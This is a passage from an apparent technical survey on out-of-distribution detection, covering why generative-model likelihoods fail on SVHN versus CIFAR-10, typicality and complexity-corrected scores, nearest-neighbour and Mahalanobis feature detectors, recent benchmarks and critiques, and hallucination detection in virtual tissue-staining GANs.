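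The result held throughout training and was not due to a few odd pictures. Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed it, so one bad training run does not explain it either. Glow also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing pictures it was trained on. But when trained on house numbers, Glow did not prefer CIFAR-10 photographs, so the effect runs in one direction.

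In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) report that the simple detector, which flags images with low likelihoods, had an AUROC of 0.083 on house numbers when using Glow trained on CIFAR-10. This is far worse than guessing. Flagging high likelihoods instead would not solve the problem, because the simple detector is perfect on pictures of random noise, and a reversed detector would miss all of those pictures.

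This is also a problem for the definition of a hallucination as any output with density q(x) ≤ ε. Under these models, a cut-off low enough to accept most real photographs would accept nearly all pictures of house numbers as well.

### Why the densest point is almost never sampled

A point can have a very high density and still almost never turn up in a sample. One example uses a point x with 3,072 coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density of x is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, where ‖x‖ is its distance from the centre. The square of each coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² is about 3,072 and the distance is about √3,072 ≈ 55.4. This distance varies little between samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

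At the centre ‖x‖² is 0, so the log-density is about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, which means the density is about e^1,536 times higher. But practically no samples land near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the distance from the centre, from 55.4 units to 27.7, raises the density by a factor of about 2^1,660 but shrinks the available volume by a factor of about 2^3,072, so a sample is about 2^1,410 times less likely to land there.

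A detector that flags low densities would treat the centre as the least suspicious point. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that something similar happens with pictures of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model gives these pictures a high likelihood but never generates any that look like them.

The region where samples fall is called the typical set. For a single picture x, the set contains every x for which |−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε, where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the model's samples, and ε is a small tolerance. In the bell-curve example, it is a thin shell about 55.4 units from the centre.

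### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test for batches of M pictures:

1. Train a density model, and keep some familiar pictures aside for validation.
2. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training pictures.
3. Draw many random batches of M validation pictures. For each batch, measure the gap between its average −log p(x) and H, ignoring the sign.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these gaps.
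5. Flag a new batch if its gap exceeds the threshold.

The test ignores the sign of the difference from the expected likelihood, so it flags batches whose likelihood is either too high or too low. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% in both cases.

It did much worse on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in 100 categories, flagging only about 20% of batches even when each contained 150 pictures. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same likelihoods as celebrity faces it hadn't seen, so no threshold could separate them.

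The dependence on batches is a serious weakness. Averaging over a batch removes much of the large variation in likelihood between pictures, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that in most applications, inputs don't arrive in batches that are either all familiar or all unfamiliar.

Serrà and colleagues tried a version that scores a single picture by how far its log-likelihood is from the average. This two-sided score had an AUROC of 0.845 on house numbers but only 0.458 on celebrity faces, where the simple likelihood had reached 0.621. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar trade-off with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. The two-sided score raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it on faces from 0.88 to 0.77.

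### Simple pictures score higher

Typical sets explain how an unfamiliar picture can have a high likelihood, but not why house numbers in particular do. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested in 2018 that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its colour values have roughly the same averages but vary less. For a simplified Glow, they derived an approximate formula in which this smaller variance gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. As the formula predicts, fading pictures towards grey raised their likelihood.

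Serrà and colleagues argue that complexity is the underlying factor, and they measured it by how far an ordinary compression program could shrink each picture. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. They also averaged pictures of random noise over larger and larger blocks, down to a single colour, and the likelihood rose as the pictures became simpler.

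They therefore proposed the score S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score means that the model does poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. Zhang and colleagues report that one such compressor, FLIF, needs 4.19 bits for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN. With the Glow figures above, the average score is 3.46 − 4.19 = −0.73 for photographs and 2.39 − 2.93 = −0.54 for house numbers, so house numbers are now rated as less familiar. However, the result depends on the compressor, as the AUROC on house numbers was 0.950 with FLIF but 0.787 with PNG.

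Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why such a correction should help. For pictures from any source Q, the average of −log p(x) equals H(Q) + KL(Q‖p). The first term is the source's entropy, which measures how varied its pictures are. The second measures how poorly the model matches the source. OOD detection requires the second term, but the likelihood gives only the sum of the two.

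Training on CIFAR-10 instead of SVHN seems to add little to the bits used to encode house numbers. A Glow model trained on SVHN used 2.057 bits per dimension, and the CIFAR-10 model used 0.33 more, much less than the gap of about 1.08 bits between photographs and house numbers.

### Texture counts for more than meaning

The penalty may be small because most of the likelihood comes from local texture, which many kinds of pictures share. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows largely predict pixels from their neighbours. A flow trained on clothing could predict handwritten digits just as well, since a pixel surrounded by black is probably black in both.

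Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training a PixelCNN to predict each pixel using only pixels within three positions of it. Its samples had plausible texture but depicted nothing recognisable. It needed 3.25 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 3.12 for the full model, and both models needed 2.13 on house numbers. Learning about larger structures therefore helped the full model slightly with photographs and not at all with house numbers.

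They then divided the full model's likelihood by the local model's, which cancels most of the contribution from texture. The table compares this ratio's AUROC with that of the other scores for models trained on CIFAR-10. The Glow results come from Serrà and colleagues and the PixelCNN results from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model and score | House numbers | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Glow: likelihood | 0.083 | 0.621 |
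| Glow: distance from average log-likelihood | 0.845 | 0.458 |
| Glow: likelihood corrected for compressed size | 0.950 | 0.863 |
| PixelCNN: likelihood | 0.113 | 0.602 |
| PixelCNN: full likelihood divided by local likelihood | 0.969 | 0.949 |

The simplicity and texture explanations overlap, because a simple picture is largely one whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours. Texture seems to be the best-supported explanation, since the local model reproduced the high scores for pictures of house numbers without learning anything about objects.

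Simple models can fail in the same way as deep networks. Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting pictures of house numbers. They then used the same model to predict each value in a picture from earlier ones. Testing whether the prediction errors were correlated gave an AUROC of 0.95. The model could therefore be used to detect house numbers, but its likelihood was the wrong score to use. The result also suggests that distinguishing these two datasets is a poor test of whether a model has learned what pictures show.

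### The choice of prior

Another explanation concerns the prior, the distribution from which a flow or VAE draws its random numbers. The prior is usually a single bell curve, while real data often form separate clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) argue in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* that a model that has to stretch one cluster into several will leave regions of high likelihood in the gaps between them.

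They first trained small flows on two clusters of points in a plane. With a single bell curve as the prior, points in the gap between the clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of familiar points. With two bell curves, the average in the gap fell to −40.11.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then trained models on pictures of trousers and sneakers, again using one bell curve or two as the prior. The second bell curve greatly reduced the likelihood of handwritten digits. But digits still had a high likelihood under a model with one bell curve trained only on trousers or only on sneakers, even though its training data had just one cluster. The prior clearly matters, but a mismatch in the number of clusters can't fully explain the high likelihoods. They used small subsets because the method would need many clusters to cover a full dataset.

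*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues more generally that a badly fitting model can assign its highest density to a region with hardly any data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem agree that poor fit probably plays a part. If house numbers and photographs never overlapped, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers a density of zero.

### Why a GAN has no likelihood to test

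None of these scores work directly on a GAN, because its generator makes sampling easy but provides no formula for the density of a given picture. To calculate that density, a program would have to find every list of random numbers z that produces exactly that picture and work out how densely the outputs are packed around it.

Usually no such z exists. Generators typically start from far fewer random numbers than a picture contains, so their outputs form a thin sheet in the space of all possible pictures. A new photograph and a picture of a house number will both almost certainly lie off the sheet, where the density is zero. A flow avoids this because it is invertible and starts from as many random numbers as the picture has colour values.

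Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of both studies for this reason. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) mentions a method for approximating a GAN's density, but notes that the method's inventors reported no comparable results on detecting anomalies. The GAN's discriminator can't replace a density estimate, because it is trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, and an unfamiliar picture of a house number is still real.

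### Density-based detection in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models still have this problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that their likelihoods also depend heavily on a picture's complexity, and proposed another correction for it. Some newer detectors use other properties of the model, such as the covariance in *EigenScore* (2025). Perplexity is a likelihood-based score for language models (see the case of the summariser and the translator).

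Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a continuous flow, which is related to diffusion models and turns noise into pictures along an exactly reversible path. They run the flow backwards to turn a picture into 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a bell curve if the picture is familiar. One statistic checks whether the numbers have the right distribution, and another checks whether they contain leftover patterns. The score is the more suspicious of the two results.

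This test would flag the centre in the earlier example, since 3,072 zeros look nothing like draws from a bell curve. It works on single pictures, and Bomatter and colleagues report that it consistently beat both the likelihood and the typicality score when they tested models on collections the models weren't trained on. Familiar pictures are enough to set the test's false-alarm rate, but not to predict how often it will detect unfamiliar ones.

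The way researchers prepare pictures can also make a detector look much better than it is. Bomatter and colleagues cite DiffPath, a detector that measures how a picture changes as a diffusion model turns it into noise. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the lower-resolution pictures, which made them blurry. When they shrank the higher-resolution pictures, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

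In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) point out that density depends on how one represents the data. Stretching one region of the space lowers the density there, which can change which of two pictures has the higher density without changing either picture. They prove that flagging low densities is the best possible method if unfamiliar data are spread evenly over the space. Pictures of house numbers are not spread evenly over the space of pixels, so they looked for a more suitable space.

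Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on embeddings from an image classifier instead of on pixels. For CIFAR-10, this largely solved the original problem, with an AUROC of 0.93 on house numbers. For the larger ImageNet-200, the AUROC was only 0.52 on near-OOD pictures and 0.64 on far-OOD pictures. A single bell curve fitted to the same embeddings scored 0.71 and 0.77, and a nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.82 and 0.93. The researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed more training.

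## A nearest-neighbour threshold on image features

Järve and colleagues found that a simple nearest-neighbour distance beat their diffusion model on ImageNet-200. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version of this detector. It needs a trained image classifier and its training images, but no density model. Sun and colleagues designed it for classifiers, but others have since adapted it to GANs (see the tissue-staining GAN).

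### The algorithm

An image classifier processes a picture in layers. The second-to-last layer outputs the embedding φ(x), and the last layer turns this embedding into a score for each category. The detector uses only the embedding:

1. Compute the embedding of every training picture, divide it by its own length, and store the result, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖.
2. Do the same for the new picture to get z*.
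3. Measure the straight-line distance from z* to every stored embedding and sort the distances. The k-th smallest is the nearest-neighbour distance r_k(z*).
4. Flag the picture if r_k(z*) is greater than the cut-off τ.

Engineers set τ using only familiar pictures, typically so that 95% of them pass. With 200 familiar pictures that the classifier did not train on, they could sort the 200 distances and set τ to the 190th smallest. They could also use the training pictures, but the program must then leave each picture out of its own search, because otherwise its nearest neighbour would be itself, at distance zero.

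This method keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%, provided that later familiar pictures resemble the ones used to set τ. It doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate, because that depends on where OOD pictures fall in feature space.

### A worked example

Suppose each embedding has only two values, so normalised embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1. Five training pictures lie at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and k = 2. The straight-line distance between two points θ degrees apart is 2 sin(θ/2).

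The pictures at 10, 20 and 30 degrees each have two neighbours 10 degrees away, so their nearest-neighbour distance is 2 sin 5° = 0.174. For the pictures at 0 and 40 degrees, the second neighbour is 20 degrees away, at a distance of 0.347. With only five pictures, a cut-off that passes at least 95% must pass them all, so τ = 0.347.

A new picture at 90 degrees is 50 degrees from its nearest neighbour and 60 degrees from its second nearest. Its distance to the second nearest is 2 sin 30° = 1.0, so the detector flags it. A new picture at 45 degrees is 5 and 15 degrees from its two nearest neighbours. Its distance to the second nearest is 0.261, so it passes.

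The picture at 45 degrees passes even if it belongs to a new category. If the five training pictures show cats and the new one shows a dog, the detector accepts the dog because its embedding is close to those of the cats. Lowering τ to 0.25 would flag the dog, but also the cats at 0 and 40 degrees.

### Choosing k and preparing the embeddings

A larger k protects against stray training examples. Suppose a mislabelled training picture lies at 88 degrees and τ stays at 0.347. With k = 1, the picture at 90 degrees would be only 0.035 from its nearest neighbour and would pass as familiar. With k = 2, the detector still flags the picture, because its second neighbour is at 40 degrees, a distance of 0.845. But if k is too large, the k-th neighbour of an ordinary picture may belong to another category, and the distance becomes a worse measure of how familiar the picture is.

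Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and used a validation procedure from earlier work to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they stored only 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, the best k fell to 10, the same fraction of the stored embeddings as before, and accuracy barely changed.

Normalisation matters much more. Without it, the distance depends on the lengths of the embeddings as well as their directions, and familiar pictures tend to have longer embeddings than OOD ones. Two familiar embeddings that point the same way but have lengths of 10 and 20 are 10 apart. An OOD embedding of length 5, pointing 60 degrees away from them, is only 8.7 from the one of length 10. After normalisation, the two distances are 0 and 1, so the familiar embedding is closer than the OOD one.

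In the ImageNet experiments, normalisation reduced the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as in-distribution by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. The detector must therefore have accepted nearly every OOD image without normalisation.

The third ingredient, contrastive training, is optional. Ordinary training only requires the last layer to separate the categories, so the embeddings of one category can be scattered. Supervised contrastive training pulls embeddings of the same category together and pushes those of different categories apart. Familiar pictures then have closer neighbours, so engineers can lower τ without causing more false alarms.

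### Mahalanobis distance

The main rival was Mahalanobis distance, which summarises each category by its average instead of storing every embedding. For a picture x, the score is

M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average embedding of category c and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how embeddings vary around their category's average. A high score means that the picture is far from every category.

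The matrix gives more weight to displacements in directions where familiar embeddings vary little. If the embeddings have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in two uncorrelated directions, a displacement of one unit adds (1/2)² = 0.25 to the score in the first direction and (1/0.5)² = 4 in the second. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance also works on text (see the case of the summariser and the translator).

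Mahalanobis distance treats each category as a bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on real embeddings and found that the categories did not have that shape. The nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about shape, but it requires storing embeddings and searching through them.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The miss rate is the share of OOD pictures that the detector fails to flag. All miss rates in this section use a cut-off that flags 5% of familiar pictures. The table shows results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

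| OOD pictures | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour with contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.24% | 27.97% | 2.42% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.73% | 18.50% | 1.78% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.02% | 24.68% | 20.06% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% | 8.09% |
| Places | 83.50% | 47.84% | 23.02% |
| Average | 37.94% | 29.15% | 11.07% |

All three detectors caught most of the house numbers that the density models had missed. With ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest-neighbour distance on three of the five collections, but it did so badly on the other two that its average was worse. A user who does not know which kind of OOD picture to expect might reasonably prefer the nearest-neighbour detector for its consistency.

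Near-OOD pictures were harder to detect. Even with contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 38.83% of the pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things. Mahalanobis distance missed 45.50% with the same embeddings.

These figures measure only how well the detector separates OOD pictures from familiar ones. The classifier with ordinary training mislabelled about 6% of new CIFAR-10 photographs, and the scoring counts a mislabelled photograph as a success if the detector accepts it as familiar.

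On ImageNet, the average miss rate over four out-of-distribution collections was 54.68% for nearest-neighbour distance and 87.43% for Mahalanobis distance. Contrastive training reduced the nearest-neighbour average to 38.47%, although it raised the miss rate on textures from 10.90% to 15.55%. With contrastive training, the detector missed 30.18% of pictures from the wildlife collection iNaturalist and 59.15% of places.

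### What the theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their rule is equivalent to an optimal one. Suppose that a share ε of incoming pictures is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture with embedding z is familiar is

p(familiar | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)],

where p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and OOD embeddings.

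The nearest-neighbour distance gives an estimate of p_in. If k of the n stored embeddings lie within r_k of z, the density there is roughly k/(c·n·r_k^(m−1)), where m is the number of values in an embedding and c is a constant. A short distance therefore means a high density of familiar pictures. The exponent is m − 1 because normalised embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere.

No one knows p_out in advance, so the theorem assumes that OOD embeddings are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the region where familiar embeddings are dense, and never fall inside it. Under this assumption, the probability that a picture is familiar depends only on r_k. Flagging pictures with large distances is then equivalent to flagging those whose estimated probability of being familiar is too low.

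The assumption excludes the dog at 45 degrees, because its embedding lies among those of the cats. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for near-OOD pictures. Järve and colleagues' proof that flagging low-density inputs is optimal also assumes that unfamiliar data is spread evenly.

The theorem also concerns the estimated density, which may be far from the true one. Part of the error bound shrinks in proportion to (k/n)^(1/(m−1)). The CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, which gives 0.001^(1/511), or about 0.987, so this part has barely shrunk. It would be smaller if real embeddings effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, as they may, but the experiments are better evidence for the detector than the theorem is.

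### Benchmark results in 2026

OpenOOD is a widely used set of tests for these detectors. For ImageNet, it treats the datasets SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD, and Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far-OOD, according to *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on these and other collections. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the paper's eight ImageNet classifiers. Each figure is the lowest miss rate any detector achieved on that collection, so a user who picked one detector in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The last column uses smaller samples from which other researchers had removed pictures of objects that belong to ImageNet's categories.

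| OOD collection | Lowest miss rate | Lowest miss rate on the cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | already cleaned |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | already cleaned |

Many apparent misses in the older collections were therefore not mistakes. In Species, for example, a detector was penalised for accepting pictures that did show ImageNet objects. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports a copy of an ImageNet validation picture among pictures labelled far-OOD.

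Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from ImageNet's validation pictures. They started with those that an earlier project had failed to match to any of the 1,000 categories, and kept the 655 that showed an identifiable subject outside those categories. For example, one picture labelled as a weasel shows a tayra, a related animal that has no category in ImageNet. These pictures were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so differences in style or resolution give a detector little help.

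Nearest-neighbour distance did poorly on this test, missing between 75.3% and 91.5% of the pictures depending on the classifier. The best detector for six of the eight classifiers was Mahalanobis++ or its relative variant, which apply Mahalanobis distance to normalised embeddings. For DINOv3-7B, a large classifier, normalisation reduced the miss rate of Mahalanobis distance from 93.0% to 74.8%. So some of the nearest-neighbour detector's original lead may have come from normalisation rather than the use of nearest neighbours.

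Better classifiers have lowered miss rates considerably, but mostly on the easier collections. Replacing ResNet-50, an older network, with EVA02-L reduced the lowest miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k only from 80.2% to 65.0%, while the average over the other 14 collections fell from 57.1% to 21.2%.

### The argument that distance answers the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no better distance will solve this problem. A distance in a classifier's feature space shows whether a picture's features are unusual, but the user wants to know whether the picture comes from a different distribution. A picture from a different distribution can have ordinary features, because the classifier is trained only to separate its own categories and may not learn the features that would separate a new category from them.

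In their simplest experiment, they trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it labelled with about 95% accuracy. They then tried to detect dogs using Mahalanobis distance, but the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier had not needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped almost completely. This is the same problem as the dog at 45 degrees, but in a real network, and it would also affect a nearest-neighbour distance.

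In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from missing features. They took four ImageNet classifiers and trained a linear detector on their embeddings of both familiar and OOD pictures. A detector in practice would not have the OOD examples to train on, so they treat this one's performance as an approximate ceiling. On difficult collections even this detector made errors, which they call irreducible.

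"Irreducible" may be slightly too strong, because a non-linear detector could find differences that a linear one misses. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared linear and non-linear detectors on ImageNet classifiers with a different set of tests. When they fitted and tested each detector on pictures from the same OOD collection, a small neural network did only slightly better than a linear detector, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.989.

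Li and colleagues also found that irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. They reduced the embeddings to fewer components, chosen to maximize the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on a given OOD collection. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best components for one collection made detection worse on others, so engineers cannot choose them without knowing what kind of OOD pictures to expect.

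Lee and Kang found the same problem when they fitted a linear detector to examples of OOD pictures. The table gives the detector's AUROC on new pictures from the same collection, and on pictures from a collection left out of the fitting. The last column is for a distance-based score that uses no OOD examples.

| Familiar data | Same OOD collection | Unseen OOD collection | No OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
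| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did very well on the usual test, but on an unseen collection it did worse than the score that used no OOD examples. It had largely learned to recognise particular collections. Tuning a single number on a separate OOD collection did not inflate the results this way, so choosing one setting, such as k, is probably much safer than fitting a whole detector.

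The critique also covers detectors that flag pictures when the classifier assigns low confidence to its label. Li and colleagues tested several of these detectors on striped textures. The detectors did about as well as guessing because the classifiers assigned high confidence to wrong labels. Such detectors also tend to flag familiar pictures that show several objects, where more than one label could be right.

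Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to criticise density models on different grounds. The probability that a picture is OOD depends on p(x | OOD)/p(x), but a density model of familiar pictures estimates only p(x). Sun and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theorem by assuming a form for the density of OOD embeddings.

### Larger models and training on outliers

Li and colleagues tested whether scale would solve the problem by comparing twelve models of different sizes. The largest, ViT-G/14, was trained on internet images. Features became more useful as models grew, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult near-OOD dataset, the linear detector's AUROC with ViT-G/14 was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and every ordinary detector did worse than the linear one.

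Some apparent gains from scale also come from familiarity with the test data. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that many strong models use in training. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for models trained on ImageNet-21k, while accuracy on ImageNet itself hardly changed. EVA02-L is one such model, so its lowest miss rate of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD probably overstates how well it would detect subjects it had never encountered.

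*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that as classifiers became more accurate, OOD detection first improved and then declined. It attributes the decline to training techniques that raise accuracy but compress the feature space, so that familiar and OOD images overlap more.

Another proposed remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of OOD pictures. When Li and colleagues tried it with CIFAR-10, detection improved on most collections of new subjects, though not on handwritten digits. But the classifier's accuracy fell by over 10% on pictures of the usual subjects under changed conditions, such as added noise. In many applications that loss outweighs the better detection, because users would rather have a correct label for a noisy picture than a warning about it.

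They also trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an explicit "other" category whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. This approach can work if the "other" examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive, but that is hard to arrange when those inputs are all different.

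### Replies to the critique

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to Li and colleagues by arguing that some detector failures come from faulty tests. One test on scanned documents treated memos as OOD, even though the model had trained on memos and the detector's store of familiar examples contained them. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.634, which rose to 0.924 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model.

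He presents this as a complement to their critique, not a rebuttal. Even in his corrected tests, a linear detector given OOD examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. Correcting the tests therefore removes some of the failures that Li and colleagues describe, but not the underlying problem.

It is also debatable whether a close-up of stripes should count as unfamiliar to a model trained on zebras. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that the textures detectors wrongly accept often have stripes or freckles, which also appear on zebras and bananas in ImageNet. The experiment with stripes also tested the classifier's confidence rather than nearest-neighbour distance. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with ordinary training, flagging low confidence missed 68.00% of textures, while nearest-neighbour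 distance missed 10.90%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the features themselves can be good enough. They used models that embed pictures and words in the same space, so a program can compare a picture directly with a category's name. A method called NegLabel compares the picture with the names of the familiar categories and with a list of other names, and flags the picture if too much of the total similarity goes to the other names.

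NegLabel missed 68.9% of the pictures in Fi-ImageNet-1k when it used SigLIP2-g, one of the largest of these models, and a list of other names from a general dictionary. It missed 51.3% with names that a language model had suggested as close relatives of each ImageNet category, and only 6.0% when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave it the true names of the OOD subjects.

The embeddings therefore contained enough information to separate nearly all of these pictures from the familiar ones. This counts against the idea that networks always represent near-OOD pictures the same way as familiar ones, at least for models trained on a very wide range of pictures and text. But it supports the other half of Li and colleagues' argument, because the method needed the unfamiliar subjects to be specified.

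## Nearest-neighbour detection in a GAN that stains tissue images

Sun and colleagues designed their nearest-neighbour detector to find unfamiliar inputs. Oh and colleagues adapted it to predict whether a GAN's output will be wrong. Their GANs perform virtual staining, which replaces a chemical step in diagnosing disease.

Before pathologists examine a slice of tissue under a microscope, a laboratory stains it with dyes. The most common pair, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei blue or purple and the rest of the tissue pink. Other stains mark particular proteins. According to *Pathology-Guided Virtual Staining Metric for Evaluation and Training* (2025), chemical staining can take from tens of minutes to several hours. Virtual staining, which uses software to generate an image of the stained tissue, takes seconds or minutes. It can start from an image of unstained tissue or of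 tissue treated with another stain.

*A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual stain of a transplanted lung that looked good but lacked many of the immune cells visible in the real stain. A pathologist relying on the virtual stain could have missed that the patient was rejecting the organ.

Hallucination here means a mismatch between the generated stain and the real one. Oh and colleagues measure it with three metrics. PSNR compares pixels, MS-SSIM compares local structure at several scales, and LPIPS compares network features. The detector has to predict these scores without the real stain, since a laboratory that had it would not need the GAN.

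### Three sources of hallucination

Oh and colleagues trace hallucinations to the data, the training and the inputs a GAN receives in use. They tested each source by changing one part of a GAN that generates H&E images of prostate tissue. The GAN's inputs are images of unstained tissue, taken with a laser technique at four frequencies.

The data may be ambiguous. If two pieces of tissue look alike in the input but different after staining, the GAN cannot determine which stain is right. It still produces one, which may be plausible but will sometimes be wrong. Removing two of the four frequencies made the GAN's stains less similar to the real ones.

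Training may also fail to determine the correct output for a patch. Many different networks can fit the training data and do equally well on validation images yet disagree about that patch, and nothing in the training favours the one that is right. This problem is worse with small datasets and with methods that do not use matched pairs. Replacing Pix2PixHD, which trains on matched pairs, with CycleGAN, which does not, lowered the similarity again. Unequal shares of healthy and diseased tissue can add the bias that Cohen and colleagues found in brain scans.

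Finally, the inputs may change. A hospital may use a different scanner or treat different patients, or a slide may show a disease that was absent from the training data. An attacker could also alter an image too slightly for anyone to notice.

### Why OOD detection is not enough

Only the last of these sources involves unfamiliar inputs, so Oh and colleagues reject OOD detection as a substitute for hallucination detection. Their ablations support the argument in both directions.

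An unfamiliar input does not always cause a hallucination. Damaging the test images with noise, blur, missing pixels and similar faults lowered the average MS-SSIM only from 0.464 to 0.435, where 1 means identical. The damage affected some patches much more than others. A detector that flagged every damaged image would therefore reject many that the GAN stained about as well as the undamaged versions.

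A familiar input does not guarantee a good stain either. The similarity scores for ordinary and damaged images overlapped heavily, and the GAN hallucinated even on images from its own training set. Oh and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of ordinary patches in two dimensions. Some of the worst-stained patches were surrounded by many others, and some isolated patches had good stains. Such plots can distort distances, so the overlap in scores is better evidence.

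The experiment with damaged images tested only one kind of unfamiliar input, because the damage left the tissue itself unchanged. For new diseases and cell types, Oh and colleagues rely on a comparison with classifiers. A classifier trained on cats and trucks cannot label a dog correctly, because it has no label for dogs. A GAN has no fixed list of answers, so it could in principle stain a new kind of cell correctly. They cite a large study in which virtual staining worked on new cell types. The study shows that this is possible, but a hospital would also need to know how often it fails.

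### A store of well-stained patches

The detector starts from the nearest-neighbour method but changes what it stores:

1. Take several thousand training patches that have real stains, run the GAN on them, and measure how closely each output matches the real stain.
2. Set aside a quarter of the patches for tuning. From the rest, remove those with the worst outputs. At a pruning level of q = 0.75, a patch stays only if it ranks in the best quarter on all three similarity measures.
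3. For each remaining patch, take the output of one layer of the GAN and average each channel over the patch. Store the resulting embedding, z.
4. For a new patch, compute z in the same way and find r_k, its distance to the k-th nearest stored embedding after normalisation.
5. Calculate the score S = r_k × ‖z‖^γ, where ‖z‖ is the length of the new embedding before normalisation and γ controls how much the length counts. A higher score is more suspect.

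The second step changes what the distance means. Sun and colleagues store all kinds of training pictures, so a long distance indicates an unfamiliar picture. Here, a short distance indicates that the patch resembles those the GAN stains well. A type of tissue that the GAN stains badly will lie far from the store, even if it is common in the training set.

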